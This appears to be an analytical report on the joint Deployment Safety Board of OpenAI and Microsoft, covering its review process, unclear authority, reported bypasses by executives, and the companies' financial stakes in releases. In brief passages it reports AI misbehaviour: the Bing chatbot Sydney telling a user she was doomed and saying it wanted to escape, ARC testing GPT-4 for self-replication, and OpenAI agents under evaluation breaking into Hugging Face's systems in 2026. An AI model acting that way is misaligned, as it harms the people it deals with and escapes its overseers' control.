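# Joint deployment safety boards between an AI developer and its cloud partner: conflicts, independence and accountability

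## The joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its investor and supplier of computing power, set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) together to review the most capable AI models before either company deploys them. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a submission to the British government, dates the board's processes to 2021, when no law required such a board. The two companies have published little about it, mainly a few paragraphs each in October 2023. Reporters and former OpenAI insiders have since added some details, mostly about GPT-4.

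The partnership behind the board began in 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft sold access to those models and built them into its own products, including the chat feature of its Bing search engine. OpenAI (2023) said in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Either company could therefore offer the same model to the public, so one company's decision to hold it back would achieve very little if the other released it. This seems to be the best reason for a joint board, though neither company gives it as its reason.

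A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time, as GPT-4 was in 2023 but no longer is. Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, even in a limited live test like the one described in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. A cloud partner is a company that supplies computing power to a developer and sells or uses its models, and it is often an investor too. A joint board is a review body with members from both a developer and its cloud partner that decides or advises on releases. It is not entirely clear whether the DSB decides or advises. Other developers and their cloud partners could have the same arrangement, for instance Anthropic with Amazon or Google, but what OpenAI and Microsoft have written applies only to their own.

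### How a model reaches the board

Before hosting an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain asked AI companies to describe their practices in nine areas. Microsoft and OpenAI each answered, and Microsoft asked that the two answers be read together. Microsoft's answer describes procedure in more detail.

The process starts with a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers a review or a safeguard. Microsoft writes that the two companies defined these thresholds together and that a model that meets one goes to review before its "first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream deployment" presumably covers an already released model that one of the companies wants to build into something new. Neither company specifies the thresholds in its account of the board.

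OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers for cyber offence. A model can reach the middle tier by automating whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It can reach the top tier by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. Because these criteria are published, people can dispute them or test a model against them. They can't do either with the board's thresholds, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether a given model should have gone to review.

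The review process is also slightly circular. Microsoft includes "model capability discovery" in the review's scope, which means finding out what the model can do, but a model has to show a certain capability before the review begins. Presumably somebody runs early tests, or estimates capability from the scale of the training run, and sends the model for review if it looks strong enough. The two companies do not explain who decides this, or whether one can object when the other decides that a model falls short.

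Once a review is under way, staff prepare written evidence, which Microsoft calls "detailed artefacts". Microsoft writes of "our teams", which appears to mean teams from both companies, since it says they draw on its own Responsible AI Standard (an internal rulebook) and on OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. The artefacts record how the two organisations "mapped, measured, and managed" the risks. These terms come from a risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mapping is finding out what could go wrong, measuring is finding out how often and how badly it does, and managing is doing something about it. The evidence includes results from adversarial testing, where people deliberately attack the model to find its failures, and from outside evaluators "as appropriate". Microsoft does not say who decides what is appropriate. It also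 does not mention the board ordering its own tests, so by this description the board works from evidence that the companies' own teams have assembled.

OpenAI's submission describes findings that such a file might have held for GPT-4, though OpenAI does not say which of them went to the board. Outside testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They found that access to the model was not enough by itself to let someone build such a weapon, but that it sometimes saved several hours of research. Cybersecurity contractors found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities if the source code fit in the model's working memory, but that it was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help.

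These findings are useful, and the several hours saved on weapons research are a real effect. To judge whether that effect is a reason to stop a release, the board would have to decide how much added risk it would accept. OpenAI and Microsoft have not published a standard for that decision.

The board then reviews the file, a step OpenAI describes in slightly more detail than Microsoft does. OpenAI reports "a strong emphasis on adversarial testing" and explicit attention to alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. It also says the board deals with deployment and has no part in earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain scale.

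After the joint review, Microsoft runs a separate safety review for its own products, examining the product rather than the model alone. This is sensible because the same model can behave quite differently inside a search engine, with filters around it and web pages to draw on. Microsoft gives Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 among other technologies, as an example of how it handles risk at both levels. It tested the underlying model with OpenAI, then led numerous rounds of adversarial testing on the application before a limited preview. It also built new measurements for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), harmful content, and claims unsupported by the source material. To reduce these problems, Microsoft released the product in steps, added links to sources, filtered the output, wrote standing instructions for the model and capped the number of exchanges in a session.

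Microsoft alone runs the product review. It checks what Microsoft ships but, by Microsoft's description, not ChatGPT or OpenAI's direct sales to developers, where any further checks are OpenAI's own. Two successive reviews can also weaken each other. A board may approve a doubtful model because it expects product engineers to add filters later, and the engineers may take that approval as a sign that the model is basically sound. Neither submission contains evidence that this happened, but it is a known hazard of checking something twice. The remedy is to record which review is responsible for which risk.

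### What the board can refuse, and who sits on it

The two submissions describe the board's power differently. Microsoft uses the word "review" throughout, which might mean that the board only advises. OpenAI writes that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On this wording, the board could presumably also refuse approval, to Microsoft as well as to OpenAI.

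OpenAI's version deserves more weight because it addresses the question directly and Microsoft's does not contradict it. But one verb in a policy document is weak evidence of a veto. Neither company explains whether a refusal stops the release, whether the chief executives can overrule the board, or whether the company that wanted the release can resubmit a revised file the following week.

The accounts also differ on how much the board had done by then. OpenAI calls GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", while Microsoft says the companies had used the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". Both statements can be true if other models went to the board between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and October of that year. One may have been DALL-E 3, an image generator released that October, which OpenAI describes as a frontier model, though neither company says the board reviewed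 it. Microsoft may instead be counting reviews of weaker models that never met the threshold. If GPT-4 was the first model to qualify, the board had no mandatory cases in its early life, which makes the 2021 date less impressive.

In the passages that describe the board, OpenAI and Microsoft name no members or chair, give no quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid decision) or voting rule, and do not commit to publishing the board's decisions. These details determine whether a joint board is joint in practice. For example, if each company held three of six seats and decisions required a simple majority, neither could approve a release on its own votes with everyone present. But if the quorum were three, one company's members could approve a release while the other's were away. If the chair had a casting vote, the chair's company would win every tie. If decisions had to be unanimous, any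 single member could block a release, so the companies would fight mainly over who was appointed. Any of these arrangements would be consistent with what OpenAI and Microsoft have published.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book about OpenAI that Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote from insider accounts. According to the excerpt, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that a "joint safety committee with Microsoft" had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and one director, Helen Toner, later learned that the committee had approved only one of them. If the account is right, the joint body considered individual features as well as whole models, and could approve one feature in a batch without approving the others. That fits OpenAI's word "approves" better than Microsoft's "review". However, the account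 is second-hand and does not include who voted or how.

Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the methods of "OpenAI's safety board" became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running log of the case. She also said there was no clear-cut way to test models for safety, so some of the disorder may have come from the state of the science rather than from the board. The log links the board only to OpenAI, so she may not have meant the joint one.

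### Other bodies with similar names

Much of the reporting has the same uncertainty, because OpenAI and Microsoft between them have several bodies that a witness might loosely call a safety board. Three come up often.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal group of OpenAI leaders. It evaluates risks and makes recommendations to leadership, according to OpenAI's update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Leadership can accept or reject these recommendations under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks.

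The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the staff and is made up of directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is joining the committee.

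The Responsible AI Council is a Microsoft body. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, co-chaired it in 2023. It brings senior leaders together with research, engineering and policy teams to settle hard questions across the company.

As described, each of these bodies belongs to one company, and only the DSB belongs to both. People don't always make clear which kind they mean. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about an "internal safety board" that reviewed new models. She may have meant the DSB, which could be called "internal" because all its members work for the two companies, or a body within OpenAI.

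In April 2024 Microsoft took down WizardLM-2, a language model that Beijing-based researchers had published without a required safety check. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* relays an employee's explanation that every model needs approval from "the company's Deployment Safety Board", which tests whether it will produce things like violent or disturbing content. The joint board has the same name but reviews only models above a capability threshold, and the review that OpenAI and Microsoft described six months earlier is less routine than testing for violent content. Most likely Microsoft had its own board with the same name, or had extended its half of the joint process to everything it published. A later mention of a "Deployment Safety Board" at Microsoft is therefore not by itself evidence that the joint board was meeting.

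### Whether the board still operates

OpenAI's later accounts of how it decides on releases give some reason to doubt the role of the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). OpenAI (2024), a safety update for the AI summit in Seoul that May, lists ten practices, and the DSB is not among them. Under the tenth, which covers release decisions, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations, company leadership "makes the final decisions", and the board of directors oversees those decisions. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had written that the DSB approved deployments by either company. The two statements are compatible if leadership makes OpenAI's own final decision and the DSB must also approve the release, but it would then be odd to call leadership's decision "final".

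OpenAI's most recent account, the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes the same chain. The company says that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to outside users. The SAG may review the resulting determinations, and the SSC may oversee them. OpenAI also mentions holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and presents that as its own step.

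The 2023 submission hints at how this could have happened. OpenAI was then drafting its Preparedness Framework and said it would use lessons from the board's review of GPT-4 to design it. It also warned that the roles of the framework and the board "may evolve over time". Microsoft also expected the process to change. Because the companies had set up the board voluntarily, they could presumably alter it or let it lapse without telling anyone.

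The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's internal bodies took over most of the board's work on OpenAI's releases, and that the joint board either lapsed or shrank into a channel between the two companies' staffs. The board's absence from OpenAI's later texts is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI was writing about its own procedures and legal duties and had no particular need to list a body it shares with a partner. The passages above contain no announcement that the board has closed. A dated record of a recent review, in one of the system cards that OpenAI publishes with new models or in one of Microsoft's annual reports on responsible AI, would overturn this reading.

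Even if the board still meets, the remit OpenAI described in 2023 would now cover a smaller part of the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on training and testing, including a policy of training frontier models without live internet access. A board that reviews only deployment would have had no say in the evaluation or the new controls.

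## The board's authority in practice, 2022 and 2023

Because OpenAI and Microsoft have not published the rules of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the best evidence of its power is how people at the two companies treated it. Three cases were reported from 2022 and 2023, before the releases of GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft reportedly tested a model on real users without the DSB's approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told the company's directors that the DSB had given approvals it had not given, and later told a colleague that a model did not need to go to the DSB.

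The authority of a board like this has three parts. The first is scope, meaning which releases must come to it. The second is binding force, meaning that a release waits for the board's approval and does not happen if the board refuses. The third is that nobody can bypass the board, which depends mostly on honest reporting. Board members don't run the servers that hold a model, so they learn of a planned release when someone at one of the companies tells them. OpenAI's directors learn of the board's decisions in the same way. An executive can therefore bypass a board that has enough scope and binding force by not reporting a release, or by claiming an approval the board never gave.

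The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suggests that the joint board's scope was narrow. OpenAI later called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for the board's review, so ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, apparently did not need it. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice before it began testing ChatGPT in public, which suggests that it did not need Microsoft's consent. OpenAI's own directors may have had less notice. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, then one of those directors, testified that they "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with them. Zilis works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so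 she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Even if she is right, the release did not break the joint board's rules as OpenAI described them.

### The Bing test in India

People in India were using a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, in November 2022, three months before Microsoft announced one to the world. Semafor found complaints about it on a Microsoft forum. The chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed" and was wasting her time. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum seemed not to know what the product was, and asked whether the post was about a Bing issue. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* also dates the public testing and its early problems to that November.

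Microsoft does not seem to have learned much from the complaints. It launched the new Bing in February 2023, and Microsoft (2023) confirmed that April that it ran on GPT-4 among other technologies. The chatbot soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI raced to reassure the public. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases, according to Semafor. A small live test is meant to show how a product behaves before millions of people use it. Indian users had described Sydney's behaviour on Microsoft's own forum, but the people in charge did not notice.

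The complaints don't prove that those users were talking to GPT-4. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This may well be true, but it doesn't identify the model the feature ran on two years later. By that account, the tests also began before the DSB existed, so Microsoft could not have asked the board about them at the outset.

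The dispute over GPT-4 became public after Roose reported on OpenAI insiders' complaints in June 2024. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam Online. The outlet places this confirmation after a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, but it was summarizing other people's reporting and may have the sequence wrong. Whatever the date, Microsoft had no reason to admit to the test if it hadn't happened, so the evidence for it no longer depends on the word of people who had left OpenAI.

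The New Yorker's investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, it found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on the investigation, quotes its account of how OpenAI's directors found out. As Tasha McCauley, a director, was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that it "was kind of completely ignored".

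These accounts do not fully agree. Madhyamam Online also reports that nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. But if OpenAI had advised against the test, someone there knew Microsoft was considering it, and by the time of the meeting at least one employee knew it had gone ahead. Perhaps "leadership" means the directors, or perhaps the advice came from staff who did not tell Altman. The New Yorker writes that he "neglected to mention" the test, which implies that he knew about it. He probably did, since staff were already calling it a breach, but this is an inference about what he knew and when.

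The first model that had to go to the board seems to have reached real users before the board had approved it. Microsoft could have argued that the test was outside the board's scope because it was small, took place in one country, and put a new model into a chat feature that had already been running for some time, which an engineer might see as an update. But by Microsoft's own account the review came before a model's first release, and this was about as early a public release of GPT-4 as there could be. The New Yorker also calls the review "required".

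The fault in India was therefore mainly that the board's approval was not binding in practice. Microsoft was supposed to wait for approval, and it faced little consequence when it did not. This isn't quite the same as defying a refusal. OpenAI's advice against the test was not a decision of the joint board, and the New Yorker wrote that Microsoft released the model "without completing" the review, so the review may still have been under way. But a board has little power if a company can release a model before the board has decided. There was also a failure of honest reporting, by Altman if he knew and kept quiet, and by Microsoft when its spokesman, Shaw, denied that the model was GPT-4. Shaw may have believed what he said, which would mean that he could not find out which model the company had tested on the public.

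Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified for Musk's side in May 2026, thought that the model used in the test posed no great risk, but she worried about the precedent it set. She said the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her view of the risk fits the results of GPT-4's early testing.

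Campbell's point about precedent seems right to me because the companies find out what the stakes are through the review. A company might skip a review because it thinks the stakes are low and still do everything properly when they are high, but it would already have made the judgement that the board was supposed to make, and with less evidence. Campbell's point would be stronger with evidence that either company later skipped a review of a more dangerous model.

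thezvi sees a more lasting cost, arguing that the episode put the idea of Sydney permanently into the text on which later models train. That is possible, but the February launch probably did far more of it. A few posts on a support forum are a tiny amount of text next to the worldwide coverage of Roose's conversation.

### OpenAI's warnings and Microsoft's licence

According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which relays the same Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI objected again before the February launch, warning Microsoft to move slowly on putting GPT-4 into Bing because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead. The warning was justified, as long conversations made Bing Chat behave erratically and Microsoft limited them to five turns within weeks.

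OpenAI wrote later that year that the DSB approved deployments by either company, which would include Bing. If OpenAI could have blocked the launch, it is odd that it gave a warning instead. Perhaps the board approved the launch while other people at OpenAI were unhappy about it. This would fit Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the joint review, which can be true of the February launch even though it was not true of the India test. Perhaps the board could only advise, or OpenAI's members could have blocked the launch but chose not to because the company needed Microsoft so much. The reporting on the warnings does not mention the board, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. But it shows that OpenAI's doubts did not delay the product.

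It is also unclear whether Microsoft's contract allowed it to release a model over OpenAI's objection. If the licence gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models without conditions, a refusal by the DSB would have rested on a separate understanding. Microsoft could then have ignored the refusal without breaking the licence, though doing so would have caused a quarrel with OpenAI. If the licence depended on the board's approval, the India test may have broken the contract and given OpenAI a legal claim. The employee who spoke to McCauley called the test a "breach", which could mean a broken safety rule or a broken contract.

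Microsoft's bargaining aims suggest a licence with few conditions. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving so much core development to it, and that he wanted to secure access to the resulting intellectual property, GeekWire reports. A company with that worry would not readily let its supplier stop a product launch. Microsoft had also won at least one veto of its own. According to New Yorker passages quoted by thezvi, as a deal with Microsoft was closing, Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI, discovered that it let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He said Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

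Later versions of the agreement don't answer the question for 2022, but they show what the companies thought worth announcing. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and would now cover models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most work, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The following April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the licence would keep the same end date but become non-exclusive. The guardrails are the closest thing to a safety condition on Microsoft's use in either description of the licence, and they are mentioned only for models built after AGI. Neither description includes a rule for a release that OpenAI opposes.

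Microsoft could go ahead with a test whatever its contract with OpenAI said. It held the weights of OpenAI's best models and ran them on its own cloud, so OpenAI could not shut them off. OpenAI could complain, take legal action if the terms allowed it, or delay handing over the next model, but none of these would have stopped a test that was already running.

### The three GPT-4 features

In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes the enhancements as "somewhat controversial", which makes the error more serious. Directors are unlikely to ask for details of a routine feature, but they may ask about a controversial one, and an assurance that the safety reviewers had approved it would persuade them to stop.

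On this account, there was no problem with scope, because the features went to the committee, and there is no sign that its decision failed to bind. If OpenAI held back the two features that lacked approval, the committee and the release process worked as intended. The fault was in the reporting to the directors, who were meant to oversee the company but believed for a time that the joint committee had approved features it had not.

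Altman may have had an innocent reason for what he said. He may have thought that approval of one feature covered the other two, or that approving those two was a formality, or he may have been repeating what a subordinate told him. Any of these could happen in a company preparing its biggest release, but they are less convincing beside other accounts of him from the same period and soon after. thezvi quotes one from early 2024, when Altman was planning an enormous venture to make computer chips. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it. The venture had nothing to do with the DSB, but the complaint is very similar.

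Toner has reasons to think badly of Altman. She voted to remove him in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned. In 2024 she said that he had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. Her claim about the three features is still better evidence than a general complaint about his character, because a record of the committee's decisions could confirm or refute it. If such a record exists, OpenAI could presumably have published it to clear Altman.

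The directors also had no reliable way to learn what the joint committee had decided. They heard from Altman, whose company wanted to release the features, and his account was corrected only because Toner later found out more. Even if he made an honest mistake, this arrangement gave the directors no way to catch it. The two companies' published descriptions of the DSB do not mention any report from it to OpenAI's directors.

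### The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

In the last case, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman had told her the company's legal department considered it unnecessary for the safety board to review a new model. Jason Kwon headed the department at the time. The court played her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. When lawyers asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The New Yorker, rather than the reported testimony, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

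Murati reportedly sent the model to the board anyway. If she did, the attempted exemption failed, and the board kept its authority because one senior executive did not simply accept another's claim that the lawyers had dealt with the question. That outcome was better than the one in India, but it depended on Murati, and a newer or more deferential technology chief might have accepted the claim.

If Murati is right, the failure was again one of dishonest reporting, but the unclear scope of the review rule made Altman's statement plausible. GPT-4 had already been through review, and a lawyer could reasonably have classed a cheaper, faster version of it as a new model above the threshold, a "downstream deployment", or an ordinary update. A chief executive in a hurry could then have mistaken "probably not necessary" for an exemption, though Murati evidently did not think this had happened. If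 the rule had listed the changes that require a fresh review, she would not have needed a legal opinion, and Altman could not have cited one.

Campbell was almost certainly referring to the joint board, because she was discussing Microsoft's release of a model through Bing, and a purely internal OpenAI committee would have had no say over that. Press accounts of the testimony tend to describe the board as OpenAI's own. TechCrunch, for instance, writes of "the company's" DSB.

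The evidence in Murati's case is less direct but still fairly good. OpenAI described the DSB's approval role in October 2023, shortly before it announced GPT-4 Turbo, and had not yet finished the framework its own staff group later used to review models. The joint board is therefore the only named body known to have had the role Murati described during the period she was talking about. It also makes sense for a chief executive to cite lawyers, since whether a model falls under an arrangement between two companies is partly a legal question.

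Toner's remark that the safety board's methods became less slapdash over time most likely also refers to the joint board, because she left OpenAI's board of directors in November 2023, though she could have been speaking loosely of all the company's testing. In the same deposition, she said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Lopatto's (2026) report from the courtroom. If she was right, even a board that saw every model and received honest reports would have had trouble knowing what it was approving.

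Murati had left to found a competing AI company, which gives her a possible reason to damage OpenAI. But some of her testimony helped Altman. According to Khaleej Times, she said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, had pressed the directors to justify removing him, and had feared that the company would fall apart. Someone who only wanted to hurt him would probably have left that out. Her main complaint was that he told different people opposite things, a particularly bad habit in a company where executives learn from one another whether a model needs review.

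### The trial and its verdict

Most of the sworn evidence about the board comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which the board was a side issue. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, argued that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the company's nonprofit mission with Microsoft's help. His lawyers brought up safety reviews largely to show that Altman was unreliable, and the jury heard from both Toner and McCauley, as Fortune (2026) reports.

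Altman's reported replies concerned his honesty in general. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. When Molo asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say so. In these answers, he neither admitted nor denied misreporting the three features or inventing an exemption for GPT-4 Turbo.

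The defence also had little need to contest the details. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. This was a fair point against Musk, but it is irrelevant to whether Microsoft skipped a review. Lopatto observed that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described.

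Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also kept the case away from safety. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* reports that when OpenAI objected to testimony from an expert witness named Russell, she told him not to discuss catastrophe or human extinction. She said the trial was about breach of charitable trust and was "not a trial on the safety of AI." Her ruling was sensible for the claims before her, but it meant that nobody had to prove how the DSB worked or what it had decided.

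*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours in May 2026 and found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge then dismissed the case. Because that finding did not depend on whether the witnesses told the truth, the jury neither cleared Altman or Microsoft over the board nor found against them. Murati's testimony is still a sworn statement by someone who was there, and Hagey's account of the three features is still reporting based on insiders.

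After Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI's new directors commissioned an outside investigation into the events around his removal. According to thezvi's account of New Yorker reporting, the inquiry focused narrowly on possible crimes and ended without a published report. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie".

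## What each company gains from a release

OpenAI and Microsoft both earn money from the models that their joint board was set up to review. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

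A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that could bias the person or body judging it. Someone can have a conflict and still judge fairly, so pointing one out is not an accusation of misconduct. On a joint board, the companies have a stake in the release, and the members have their own stakes through salary, shares, bonuses and loyalty to colleagues. A company can reduce a member's conflict by changing that person's pay or job, but it has no similar way to reduce its own interest in selling the product.

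### The terms between OpenAI and Microsoft

The two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Their announcements are short summaries of the main terms, not the contracts themselves. Several terms concern AGI or OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's shareholding | Roughly 27% | "Major shareholder", no percentage given |
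| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Still in place | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Barred for most API products | Allowed for all products, but Azure comes first |
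| OpenAI's purchases from Azure | A further $250 billion | No change announced |

Microsoft (2025) valued its shares in OpenAI at about $135 billion. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of a Microsoft filing, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, so the shares were worth about ten times the commitment. Microsoft reported that gains on OpenAI added $7.6 billion to its net income in a single quarter. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* describes Microsoft's stake as still shrinking, so its percentage has probably fallen since October 2025. The same article reports that the 2025 restructuring removed a limit on investors' profits from OpenAI, so Microsoft gains more from a very successful model than it did when the joint board began.

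OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are easier to measure than the value of the shares. Ámbito puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion for the fiscal year to June 2026. At the end of September OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions, which is not additional revenue. Nobody outside the companies knows how Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI divides between revenue share and payments for computing. According to leaked documents, the net revenue share was only $866 million in the first nine months of 2025, so computing is probably by far the larger part.

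These totals overstate what Microsoft would lose if the board blocked one model, because they measure revenue rather than profit and OpenAI pays for the computing that trains a model whether or not it is released. Microsoft would mainly lose revenue from the computing needed to run the model for customers and from its own products built on it. But over several years, revenue from training is hard to separate from revenue that depends on releases. OpenAI can only keep buying $250 billion of computing if customers or investors keep giving it money, and both are waiting for new models.

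The cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments reduces Microsoft's stake in any single release. Quartz (2026) reports that a source told CNBC the rate is 20% and did not change in April, but neither company has confirmed the figure. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts the cap at $38 billion. If both numbers are right, the payments stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue that counts towards the cap. If OpenAI would reach that total before 2030 even without a new model, the model's success would bring Microsoft its money sooner but would not increase the amount. Microsoft's gains from its OpenAI shares and from selling computing to OpenAI are not capped.

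The April agreement also removed a conflict of interest. Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments would have ended once an expert panel verified that it had built AGI. Microsoft therefore had a financial reason to prefer low estimates of a model's abilities, and OpenAI had a reason to prefer high ones, while both companies were supposed to be measuring those abilities for safety reviews. Microsoft now describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so verifying AGI would no longer end them.

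OpenAI's gain from a release is simpler. It sells access to its models, and it has committed to large payments to the companies that run them. Besides the Azure purchases, it expanded a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business by another $100 billion over eight years, according to Index.vn. A delayed model brings in no revenue, but OpenAI still has to pay for commitments like these. A delay can also hurt fundraising. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in early 2026, according to Particle News, and they were paying mostly for models that did not exist yet. Even the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose directors oversee safety through the Safety and Security Committee, has a financial interest in releases because it received a 26% stake in the restructured company.

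### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft has also had ways to influence OpenAI from outside the joint board. For example, its 2019 deal reportedly gave it the power to block a merger. An investor would want this power because a merger could have put OpenAI's technology under the control of one of Microsoft's competitors. Neither of the recent announcements mentions the power, and it may have lapsed. But it was apparently a specific right in a contract, and OpenAI and Microsoft have published nothing as definite about a right to stop an unsafe release.

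Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board of directors. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) adds that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI. A company spokesperson promised regular meetings with stakeholders and "stronger collaboration across safety and security". That might include the joint board, which the spokesperson did not name.

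The FTC also found that one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. He was therefore a director of both during the India test in November 2022. There is no evidence that he knew about the test, but if he had, he would have owed a duty to each company while the two disagreed.

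### Other developers and their cloud partners

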